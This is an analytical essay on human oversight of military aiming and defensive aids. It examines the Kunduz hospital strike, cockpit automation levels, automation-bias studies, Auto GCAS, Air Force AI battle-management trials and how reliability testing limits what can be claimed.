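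Aiming aids can prompt a pilot to break off an attack. The U.S. Navy's *Continuously Computed Impact Point (CCIP)* describes a cross that appears when a normal pull-out would bring the jet within 1,000 feet of the ground. The cross helps the pilot avoid the terrain, but no symbol appears to warn a pilot who is diving at a school.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which US Central Command released with many passages blacked out.

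The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops who were under fire. Its crew had the ground force's position, call sign and radio frequency, but no full briefing and no charts of protected sites. A headquarters officer had emailed the hospital's location at 18:47 the evening before. The email never reached the crew, and the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Headquarters didn't check that the email had arrived or pass the information by radio.

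At about 22:20, over Kunduz, the crew believed a missile was targeting them and moved away. Their new orbit was at about eight miles, according to a US statement published by the Eerste Kamer (2015), the Dutch senate. As on the hypothetical gunship, the defensive move spoiled the conditions for aiming.

Later that night an air controller with US special forces in the city radioed the correct coordinates of the next target, an Afghan intelligence service compound held by the Taliban. But when the operator of the gunship's television camera entered them, the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of the compound.

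The operator searched nearby and, about 300 metres from the field, found what he called "the only large complex in the area", which was the hospital. The fire control officer, who manages the aiming computer, moved the stored target there, "since that's most likely what it is". The navigator asked the controller whether the large complex was the objective, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban held it and that the nine were hostile.

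The gunship then returned to an orbit over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The camera operator re-entered the coordinates, and this time the camera pointed at the correct compound, which he said looked like "a county prison with cells". He told the crew that he wanted to be completely sure before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot didn't respond.

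The controller had meanwhile said that he had "great confidence in the grids passed" (the coordinates). The navigator should then have told the controller that the coordinates now led to a different building. Instead, he said they led to an open field, which was no longer true, and asked for a description.

The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the crew could see only a southern gate at the real target. They settled on the hospital. In a written statement after the strike, a crew member said they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the objective.

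The controller later asked the crew to "soften the target", which confused them, and then passed on the ground commander's request to attack. The commander thought an Afghan convoy was under fire near the compound, but the convoy was about 9 km away and nobody was shooting at it. The navigator asked whether the target was the large T-shaped building, and the controller said yes.

At 02:07 the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody acknowledged them or checked them against the list of protected sites. The gunship opened fire at 02:08 and shot 211 rounds in half an hour. Investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF later raised the death toll to 42.

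### Who could see the target?

The aiming worked. The shells hit the T-shaped building that the crew had designated, so the failure lay in the four human acts.

The gunship's crew relied on confirmations that contained very little evidence to identify the target. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see it, and the controller's video receiver wasn't working because it lacked batteries. The crew didn't know this. Cox (2020), in *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation*, traces the description of the target back through an interpreter to an Afghan soldier, who was getting it by telephone from someone the commander couldn't name. The crew also asked leading questions. The controller could say yes to "Is it the T-shaped building?" without knowing the building's shape, but would have needed that information to answer "What shape is it, and how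 far from you?"

The crew had the ground force's position and could have distinguished the target from the hospital by measuring distance from it. According to the investigation, the target was 506 metres from the ground force's compound and the hospital was 928 metres away, in nearly the same direction.

Cox, a former US Army lawyer, thinks it mattered little that the controller couldn't see the target, because the gunship had much better sensors than anyone on the ground. But a crew can see a building clearly without knowing that it is the wrong one. Cox's argument about permission is more convincing. He mainly blames the word "hostile". The ground commander wanted to protect the convoy from heavy weapons, but the crew took "hostile" to mean that they could attack everyone in the compound without seeing a threat. They had seen no weapons there, so Cox argues that they would have held their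 fire if they had understood the commander's intention. If he is right, a clear condition on the permission could have stopped the attack even though the identification was wrong.

Sisk's news report, *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'*, says that for more than an hour the crew did not believe this was their target. The transcript supports the narrower claim that the camera operator doubted the location once the gunship was overhead, and that several of the crew were unsure what the ground force wanted them to do. After the description of the gate, they had largely stopped asking which compound it was.

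Stopping the attack took far too long. About 18 of the 30 minutes of firing came after MSF first telephoned at 02:19. The special operations headquarters asked the gunship for its target's coordinates and received them, but let the firing continue. At 02:33 an officer told the operations room, "You're hitting the Trauma Center", and the last round followed at 02:37. Cox quotes someone, probably the headquarters' chief of operations, who said his first reaction was to do nothing because he didn't know what had justified the strike and gave the ground commander the benefit of the doubt. People have many chances to stop an attack that lasts half an hour, but only if they agree beforehand that a credible report of a hospital is reason enough to pause.

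### The distances, and what one degree does

Published accounts differ on how far apart the places were. Hlad (2015), in *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, reports a briefing by General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) and PBS News Hour's *Pentagon* (2016) put the controller kilometres from the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* is a set of training slides.

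| Between | Investigation | Other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target and open field | 329 m | About 300 m (Hlad) |
| Open field and hospital | About 300 m | About 400 m (Cox) |
| Target and hospital | About 400 m | About 400 m (U.S. Central Command) |
| Ground force and target | 506 m | About 400 m (U.S. Department of Defense); "miles" (Government Executive); 9 km (PBS News Hour) |

The 9 km figure probably refers to the convoy. A footnote in the investigation gives directions and distances from the ground force's compound, which can be used to check the other figures. By trigonometry, the hospital was about 440 metres south-west of the target. If the field was exactly 329 metres west of the target, it was about 260 metres north of the hospital. The hospital was therefore closer than the target to the field, the false aim point, and a crew looking for the nearest large compound would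 find the hospital first.

It takes only a small angular error to miss by this much from a distant orbit. If the camera's line of sight is off by an angle θ, the aim point moves sideways by about the distance times tan θ. For 300 metres at eight miles,

θ = arctan(300 ÷ 12,875) ≈ 1.3° with statute miles, or
θ = arctan(300 ÷ 14,816) ≈ 1.2° with nautical miles.

This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the investigation, whose technical explanation is blacked out. An even smaller angle is enough to cause an error along the line of sight, because a distant camera views the ground at a slant. Tilting the camera by about half a degree or less, from an assumed height of 5 km, would move the aim point 300 metres nearer or farther.

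The computer works out the camera's direction by adding the turret's angle to the aircraft's heading and tilt, so a slightly twisted mount, or a heading that is a degree off after a hard turn, adds its error directly to the result. These errors differ from satellite and inertial errors, which give the wrong position for the aircraft itself, but the crew sees the same symptom in both cases.

Accounts of the cause at Kunduz differ too. PBS News Hour's presenter said that the targeting system became misaligned. Government Executive reported that General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, told reporters only that the viewing angle had caused the system to come up with the wrong location. Either explanation would fit what happened next, because both would produce an error that shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. At 3 km, an error of 1.2 or 1.3 degrees moves the aim point by only 60 to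 70 metres.

### Right to doubt the first aim point, wrong to ignore the second

The crew was right not to fire. The coordinates were supposed to belong to a compound, but the camera showed an open field, so something had to be wrong. A crew that trusted the system completely would have shelled the field anyway.

The crew's mistake was to treat the doubt as settled once they had found a building. They took the first reading from a distant orbit that kept the gunship clear of missiles. The second, taken from overhead with the same coordinates, fell on a walled compound of about the right kind. That would have been unlikely if the coordinates were wrong, so the first reading gave the crew no good reason to distrust the second. Campbell said that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description".

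The description's mention of a gate on the north side was real evidence for the hospital, and it seems to have persuaded the crew. But most of the rest of the description fitted both places, and the investigators noted that it matched a typical Afghan urban area. The detail about the gate had reached the crew through at least four people, any of whom could have mixed up north and south. The coordinates had passed through fewer people, and the controller had just vouched for them.

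The crew's language may have added to the confusion, since two people can use the same name for different buildings for a long time without noticing. Soon after the camera operator compared the real target to a prison, the navigator was calling the hospital "the prison complex".

A crew shouldn't trust an aid equally throughout a flight. An aiming system can be unreliable at 01:00 and reliable twenty minutes later because the aircraft has moved, and the crew needs to know when its reliability changes.

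### What the display should show after a hard turn

A display could have made each of these errors easier to catch. None of the following needs artificial intelligence.

While the gunship was eight miles out, the camera picture could have shown an error circle like the one on a map display. The circle would have needed to grow with distance and stretch along the line of sight. If it had covered 350 metres on the ground, it would have contained both the hospital and the real target. The crew would then have been choosing between two possible targets and would have had a reason to wait for a better view.

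When the fire control officer moved the stored target to the hospital, the system could have kept the received coordinates on the screen and drawn a line from them to the designated point, labelled with its length. The line would have measured about 260 metres from the distant orbit, since the same pointing error affected both ends, and about 440 metres from overhead. If a crew has found the right building, the gap should shrink towards zero as the sensors improve, so a growing gap is strong evidence of a mistake.

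After any violent manoeuvre, the display should mark the camera's aim as unchecked until someone tests it on a landmark. At Kunduz, the crew could have used the ground force's compound as the landmark, because they had its coordinates. If they had pointed the camera there and found its aim a few hundred metres off, they could have measured the error and corrected it before looking for the target.

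Software can also check a designated point against a list of protected sites more reliably than a tired officer at headquarters can. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) reports that aircraft now carry the list from take-off. The check has to allow for the sensor's error. From eight miles out, the system would have placed the hospital some 330 metres from its true position, so an exact-match search would have missed it, but a search within 350 metres would have raised a warning. A wide search also gives more false warnings in a city with many clinics and mosques, so crews have a reason to get closer before designating anything.

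The list can't protect a hospital that nobody has entered, and a crew shouldn't read the absence of a warning as permission.

The display should also show whether the person confirming the target can see it. The controller could report this once, as "in sight", "on video" or "by description only", and the label would stay beside every later confirmation. Votel said he saw no need to change the practice of striking targets the controller cannot see. Even under that practice, the crew needs to know how far to rely on a confirmation from the ground.

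### When the aid also proposes the target

Some aids do part of the identification. Automatic target recognition software searches a camera or radar picture for objects resembling those it was trained on, then marks and names them. Cueing only marks a place worth looking at and leaves the naming to the crew. If the operator can accept a marked object with one press, the software has in practice done much of the designating as well.

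Speed is the most common worry. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an aid proposes a target every 20 seconds and a proper check takes 90 seconds. After ten minutes, the crew has received 30 proposals and checked six. They must then let most proposals go or check them less carefully.

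Extra time helps only if the crew uses it to check a proposed target against evidence independent of the aid. The Kunduz crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, under no time pressure from software, and still misidentified it. They had evidence that could have distinguished the two compounds, including the coordinates they had re-entered from overhead, but they relied on the description instead.

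Like the Kunduz crew, recognition software is weakest at telling what a building is used for. It can learn what a tank looks like, but it can't tell a hospital from a headquarters by the roof unless something visible distinguishes them. At Kunduz, nothing did so clearly from the air at night. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof, but according to Central Command the building had no internationally recognised symbol that the crew could readily see. Software that matched the controller's description against the camera picture might well have picked the hospital too, and shown a high score beside it.

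An invented example shows how much the position matters. Suppose a district has 40 walled compounds, one of them the target, and the software marks the right compound 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. On average it will mark 0.9 right compounds and 1.95 wrong ones (39 × 0.05), so a marked compound has about a 32% chance of being the target. If reliable coordinates first narrow the search to the target and one other compound, the same software marks 0.9 right and 0.05 wrong on average, and the chance rises to about 95%, a larger gain than any likely improvement in the software would bring.

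Recognition software, like a neural network that classifies radar signals, can mislabel an unfamiliar object as a familiar one. For example, it might label an ambulance of an unfamiliar make as a military truck.

A crew can still usefully check a proposed target if the aid allows it. They can look at the picture before the label appears, and compare the position with a report that didn't come from the same sensor. They can ask when the sensor took the picture, because a vehicle may have left and another arrived. They can also look at the candidates that the software ranked second and third, since the second candidate was the right one at Kunduz.

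The crew should take separate actions to accept the label, designate the point and permit release. If one press does all three, the crew can't agree that an object is a truck without also agreeing to fire at it.

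## How crews delegate tasks to aids and how well they supervise them

Asking the crew to approve each step guards against mistakes but gives them more to do. A pilot alone in a fighter may have to answer several requests within seconds while flying low under fire. British researchers worked on this problem around 2000 in the Cognitive Cockpit project, which produced the fullest early design for sharing tasks between a pilot and a set of aids.

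### The Cognitive Cockpit

*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a 2002 symposium, describes the three-year project, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's research programme. The cockpit had three software modules. One tracked the aircraft, its surroundings and the progress of the mission, and recommended actions such as jamming a radar or changing route. Another estimated how busy, alert and stressed the pilot was from brain activity, heart rate, breathing, gaze and use of the controls. The third compared the output of the other two with the mission plan and decided which tasks the computer should take over, under rules the pilot had agreed before the flight.

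The team demonstrated the system to the Ministry in March 2001. The published storyboard differs slightly from the one used in the demonstration. In it, a fighter is leaving an airfield it has just attacked, flying at 450 knots and no higher than 300 feet, when its radar warning receiver detects an unexpected missile battery. The computer proposes or starts several responses, including jamming, chaff and a turn. The chaff system fails, and while the pilot looks down to restart it, a missile approaches. The monitoring module detects where he is looking, and the cockpit repeats a voice warning until he acknowledges it. A second missile explodes close by and causes a fuel leak. The computer works out two routes to a diversion airfield and recommends one, and the pilot asks for details before choosing.

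A test pilot flew this sequence successfully several times, which showed that the modules could work together and that a pilot could handle the graded levels of authority in a scripted mission. Taylor and colleagues don't report a comparison with unaided pilots or how often the monitoring module misjudged the pilot, so the results don't show that the aids improved performance. They also designed the mission to be too hard for an unaided pilot, so the results are of little use for judging the aids on ordinary flights, where an unnecessary intervention might do more harm than good.

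### One radar threat at six levels of authority

Before the flight, the pilot gave each task one of six levels of authority, in agreements the project called contracts. The table shows one task, jamming a hostile radar, at all six levels.

| Level | What the computer may do | Pilot's authority | Who proposes jamming | What silence means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Commanded | Nothing | Full | The pilot | No jamming |
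| 1. At call | Advise, if asked | Full | The computer, if the pilot asks | No advice and no jamming |
| 2. Advisory | Advise | Accept the advice | The computer | No jamming |
| 3. In support | Advise, and act if authorised | Accept the advice and authorise the action | The computer | The proposal lapses: no jamming |
| 4. Direct support | Advise, and act unless the pilot objects | Revoke the action | The computer | Jamming starts |
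| 5. Automatic | Act | Interrupt | Nobody: the computer acts | Jamming starts and continues |

Up to level 2, the pilot operates the jammer, so there is no computer action to veto. At level 3, the computer operates it only after the pilot approves. At level 4, the computer operates it unless the pilot vetoes this in time. At level 5, the pilot can only interrupt the computer.

Levels 3 and 5 resemble the semi-automatic and automatic modes in the flare dispenser's brochure. Level 4, which has no equivalent there, saves time because the pilot needs to act only to refuse. But silence doesn't reliably show consent, because the pilot may not have noticed the message.

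The levels also differ from task to task. The storyboard's plan for the first radar has five tasks at four levels, and the next event comes nine seconds later. Jamming is at level 3. Chaff is normally at level 5 but drops to level 4 when less than 30% remains, so that the pilot can choose to save it. If the pilot does nothing, therefore, the jamming does not start, but the chaff is released moments later.

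Levels can also change during the flight. After the fuel leak, the monitoring module finds signs of stress, and the task manager raises jamming and flares from level 3 to level 4. It lowers evasive manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is short. The pilot agreed to these rules before take-off, and a display lists each change. But after the move from level 3 to level 4, the pilot's silence counts as consent instead of refusal, and this happens just when the pilot is least likely to read the display. The storyboard itself seems inconsistent about the levels, since flares fire at level 5 during the first attack but a later passage gives their planned level as 3.

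Under a simpler scheme, a pilot's silence would always mean the same thing for a given kind of response. For example, the aids could always release flares unless the pilot objected, but never release a weapon without the pilot's approval. The aids would then adapt less closely to the pilot's condition, but the pilot would have only one rule to remember for each kind of response.

### Recommendations can narrow a pilot's thinking

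Levels 2 to 4 rely on the pilot to judge the computer's advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's output instead of checking other evidence, makes that judgement less reliable.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether pilots judge an aid's advice better when they can see its confidence level. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, but half also saw its confidence level change from moment to moment. These pilots had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't help.

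Later studies reviewed in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) mostly found that displaying an aid's confidence helps people rely on it appropriately, but only when the confidence is accurate. Models can be wrong with high confidence, and a threat classifier could make this error when it encounters an unfamiliar radar.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different remedy in their own experiment. They asked 32 airline pilots to choose a diversion airport in three simulated emergencies, with eight pilots using each of four versions of an aid. The basic version listed the nearby airports with their weather, runways and other data. Another version also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The continuous version made no recommendations, but highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight so that pilots could plan ahead. The last version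 combined recommendations with continuous highlights.

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other aircraft that would also be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid used only the information shown in its table.

| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
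| --- | --- |
| Basic list | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic, even though they knew the aid did not account for it. The two pilots who received recommendations and still considered the traffic had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

It is less clear that continuous support solves the problem. Even if the combined version were no safer than recommendations alone, a gap as large as 6 to 3 in its favour would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The highlights also swayed some pilots towards Hanover by marking Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although these pilots knew that the runway was fine.

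After an engine failure, continuous highlights saved pilots about as much time as recommendations alone, which are usually justified by speed. Compared with pilots using the basic list, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations alone, 99 seconds sooner with highlights, and about two minutes sooner with the combined version. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, recommendations alone brought no clear gain over the basic list, and pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. This was probably because they already had an airport in mind and used the recommendation to confirm it, while the others had to start by checking the recommendation. The 85- and 82-second differences both fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so either could be chance.

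A diversion takes minutes, so these results apply better to routing around a missile battery than to releasing flares. They suggest that a routing aid should show threats, fuel and open airspace before it is needed, and let the crew form its own plan. A crew that first sees the computer's route on the map after the alarm will probably examine little else.

### What fighter and test pilots' trust shows

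Researchers often study how much military pilots trust an aid. Trust calibration means matching that trust to how reliable the aid is for the task at hand. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. That is sensible if the unreliable drone has a damaged sensor, but pilots should trust the others less if the fault is in software that all four share.

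Trust also depends on the stage of the flight. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a two-seat aeroplane that can fly itself. Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their flights and estimated how much they had trusted the autopilot at each point, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. They needed the most trust during landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnects the autopilot.

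Pilots sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to safety. On the ground, a test pilot occasionally steered by hand because the autopilot drove too gently. In the air, pilots tolerated rougher test manoeuvres when they flew them themselves, even though they knew the autopilot had finer control. The ratings come from five people recalling their own reactions, so they can't support precise numbers. But they suggest that the number of takeovers is a poor measure of distrust, and that designers can learn little from a quiet cruise about how a crew will behave when the risk rises.

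A crew's high trust in an aid doesn't show that the crew would catch its mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had learned to trust their system. The accident is a strong warning about automation bias in military training, but one accident can't show how often crews follow an aid's errors. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors in an aid's output and count how many military crews follow, as Zhang and colleagues did with Hanover.

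### False alarms slow crews down, and rare failures stop them checking

In the earlier invented example of a missile warning sensor, 9% of warnings were real. At that rate, about 40% of pilots would hear at least ten false warnings before their first real one (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.4). After that, a pilot who hears the tone will probably look outside or ask another crew member before turning. Checking first is reasonable when there is time, but it could easily take three seconds, which is longer than the margin for many missile launches.

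False alarms do not slow an automatic flare dispenser, but they can slow the pilot, who still has to turn the aircraft. The crew may also become so tired of wasted flares that they switch the dispenser to manual, and false alarms then slow the release of flares too.

Very rare failures cause the opposite problem. Suppose an aid makes one wrong proposal in 1,000 and a pilot sees 200 proposals a year. The chance of an error-free year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Most pilots would spend the whole year checking proposals and finding no errors, so they would gradually check less carefully.

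A more reliable aid can therefore bring less benefit than its designers expect. These invented figures compare two aids over 1,000 proposals:

| | Errors by the aid | Share the crew catches | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reliable aid | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| More reliable aid | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

The second aid makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but the number the crew misses falls only by about half. The second aid is still better, but a safety case that assumed the crew would keep catching 80% of errors would predict only 0.2 missed errors, less than a quarter of the true number.

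Telling crews to stay alert won't do much to make them check an aid's proposals, because in their experience checking is pointless. Instructors can change that experience in a simulator by making one proposal in twenty wrong and showing each crew afterwards which of the wrong ones they accepted. They should also include false warnings, and some real warnings that look false so that crews don't simply learn to reject the aid's output.

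Trusting an aid too little can also lead to fatal accidents. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, describes a US Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015, killing seven Marines and four National Guardsmen. The crew became disoriented in fog at night. They set up the automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late. The slides present this as a case of distrust, but the crew may have been too overloaded to press the switch, and an aid that needs a command is of little use to a crew that can no longer give one.

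### An aid that takes control without asking

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without a command from the pilot. It protects US F-16s and F-35s from flying into the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. According to Niedober (2014), the system uses inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a stored terrain map, projects its path ahead, compares that path with the height of the ground, and pulls the aircraft up if a collision is imminent. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

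The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. The U.S. Air Force says it should activate "only" when required to prevent a ground collision. A system that pulled up earlier might prevent a few more crashes, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might then switch it off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots, probably because the two counts stopped at different dates. For comparison, DefenceTalk reports 34 F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

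The laboratory also estimates that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them, which would mean about 74% fewer deaths. The 98% is a prediction by one of the system's developers, but the count of saves is fairly reliable. Because the aircraft's path is recorded and the ground is fixed, engineers can calculate whether the aircraft would have crashed, whereas nobody can do the same calculation for most missiles that miss.

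Pilots did not trust Auto-GCAS at first. A researcher quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* says they initially disliked technology that takes full control of their aircraft. ASASI's slides list the system's long-delayed introduction as an example of deadly distrust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), a case study of test pilots, found that trust depended on avoiding unnecessary activations, on pull-ups that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that F-16 pilots interviewed during the study's first year generally received the system well. The interviews also covered stories about the system and its reputation, which makes sense because most pilots will never need it and can only hear about it from those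 who did.

A defensive aid could be designed to intervene as sparingly as Auto GCAS, but pilots would not necessarily trust it as much. Terrain is fixed, but an enemy can change a radar's signal or a missile's behaviour after seeing what the aid does. Past successes are therefore weaker evidence of future performance for a defensive aid than for Auto GCAS. Pilots can also watch a recording of an Auto GCAS pull-up and see that the aircraft was approaching the ground. After a flare release, they often can't tell whether there was a missile, and secrecy may stop them from discussing the cases where there was one.

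Launching an interceptor unnecessarily could also do far more harm than an unnecessary pull-up. It could kill another crew, whereas the pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and causes some annoyance, though it could be dangerous in close formation. Even Auto GCAS, like any map-based terrain warning, deserves less trust when the aircraft's position is uncertain.

### Trials with battle managers, 2025 and 2026

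The most extensive recent trials of AI advice in air combat were the US Air Force's DASH series. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, rather than aircrew operating their own aircraft's defences or aiming their own weapons, though at least one came from an airborne control squadron. Software companies had about two weeks to build tools, and the battle managers then worked through simulated battles with and without the tools.

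| Trial | Speed | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 2025 | About seven times as fast as people | No more mistakes than people |
| Second, July 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | Some plans unworkable; one company's tool about 70% valid |
| Third, 2025 | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
| Combined trial, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No error rate given |
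| July 2026 | Faster, with no figure given | No error rate given |

The errors in the second trial were subtle. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said they were errors like planning a mission without the right sensor for the weather. A battle manager would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but would need expertise and time to notice the wrong sensor.

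Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, was more positive about the same trial. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports him saying that the software's error rates were similar to people's. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the 70% tool's score above 90%. The two officers' accounts are compatible, because people working fast also make bad plans. More than half of the human plans in the third trial were not viable, so matching people's accuracy is a modest standard.

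The third trial's impressive 97% figure describes only the best of several tools, and the test largely left out the problem Claude had described. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports that the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. The tools may have become much better at planning without becoming better at choosing a sensor suited to cloud. Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but The War Zone's headline, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, refers to some in the Air Force's tests.

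The tools can produce more plans than a battle manager can review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. Looking at one tool's plans for a second each would take more than 100 minutes. The tools rank their plans, so a battle manager would look at the first few. The average share of valid plans therefore matters less than how often the top-ranked plan is wrong and the battle manager accepts it, which the published results don't measure.

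The participants' trust in the tools rose during the third trial. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began as a sceptic but came to see the tools as a good starting point, with some outputs being "about 80% solutions". Using the tools as a starting point is sound if there is time to fix the other 20%. Under more pressure, the same person may adopt an output as the plan without correcting it.

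In the combined trial of May 2026, three tools from different companies worked in sequence: one identified objects, the next matched weapons and other resources to them, and the last generated plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one battle manager said that a task that had taken his team up to an hour now left time for five or more others. Errors can accumulate across the three tools. If each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A battle manager looking at the final plan might not see that the first tool had misidentified the target.

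Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the lead researcher of the July 2026 trial as saying that well-designed tools can free up an operator's mental capacity. The trial's software recorded how each run went, and those recordings could show whether battle managers use the time they save to check plans or to process more of them.

### Is consent in a few seconds a formality?

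If people follow recommendations, stop checking reliable aids and can't read most of what a fast aid produces, asking for their consent during an attack may only add delay. Some developers expect such requests to disappear. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a conference in September 2026 that people would begin in the loop but eventually start it and then stay outside it. He was talking about defending against drones from the ground, and his company sells weapons for that purpose, but a missile leaves an aircraft's crew just as little time.

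Simulator tests can measure whether a pilot's consent is a formality. Suppose a simulator gives a pilot 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and the pilot, who is rushed, accepts 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Requiring consent then prevents one mistake, blocks four or five correct responses and delays the rest. With a few more seconds and a view out of the window, the pilot might still accept 95% of the right proposals but only 30% of the wrong ones. Requiring consent would then prevent seven mistakes and block the same number of correct responses. The consent button is identical in both cases, so an air force can't tell from the design alone whether requiring consent is worthwhile.

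Where consent turns out to be useless, people can exercise authority earlier by choosing the mode, limiting where and when it applies, and deciding in advance what they will refuse. The Cognitive Cockpit's contracts worked this way. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes a related role during the fighting, in which operators of fast autonomous weapons watch for patterns in the weapons' behaviour. A gunship crew can't judge a single flash in time, but they can notice that the flare dispenser has fired three times over the same factory and change its mode. This works for flares because the first few mistakes do little harm. It would be a poor way to supervise bombs or interceptors, because people would already have died by the time the operators noticed a pattern.

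Authorizing an aid in advance can also become a formality. A pilot with twelve tasks, each with a normal level and two alternatives, would have 36 settings to approve before take-off and would probably accept the defaults. Approval means more if there are few settings, each covers a situation the crew can picture, and the approval expires at a set point in the flight so the crew has to reconsider it. The crew also needs a quick way to withdraw it.

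Crews need to rehearse refusals because people under pressure tend to carry on with what they are doing, as the gunship's crew at Kunduz did after their camera operator voiced doubts. A crew could agree before take-off that if a target's coordinates and description match different buildings, anyone on board can say "stop" and the pilot will suspend the attack until someone resolves the difference. They could then practise this in the simulator, including in scenarios where the aid turns out to have been right, so that nobody has to justify a refusal before making it.

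## Testing an aid before its decisions are trusted

A crew that decides before take-off to allow automatic flares relies on what testers learned about the dispenser months earlier. The claim "the dispenser is reliable" is of little use to them, because no trial could prove it false. A testable claim specifies the aid and its software version, the data it uses, the conditions and a failure rate. For the gunship, the claim might be that this dispenser, with this threat library, fails to release flares in time on fewer than 1 in 100 launches of shoulder-fired missiles over dry ground at night.

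That claim covers only missed launches. Unnecessary releases need a separate claim, with a rate per flight hour, and different trials to support it.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon system will work as expected. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate, and it leaves minimum reliability thresholds to later work under the Pentagon's research chief. The acceptable rate ought to depend on the harm an error would cause, since a crew can tolerate one wasted flare every 50 flight hours but not one mistaken interceptor launch.

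### What 300 clean trials can establish

If an aid's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that an aid's failure rate is below 1%, but they can't claim a much lower limit with the same confidence. An aid that fails on average once in 200 trials would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300.

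| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 5 million (the integrity risk for an LPV-200 approach) | About 15 million |

At ten simulated launches a day, 3,000 trials would take most of a year and 15 million would take about 4,000 years.

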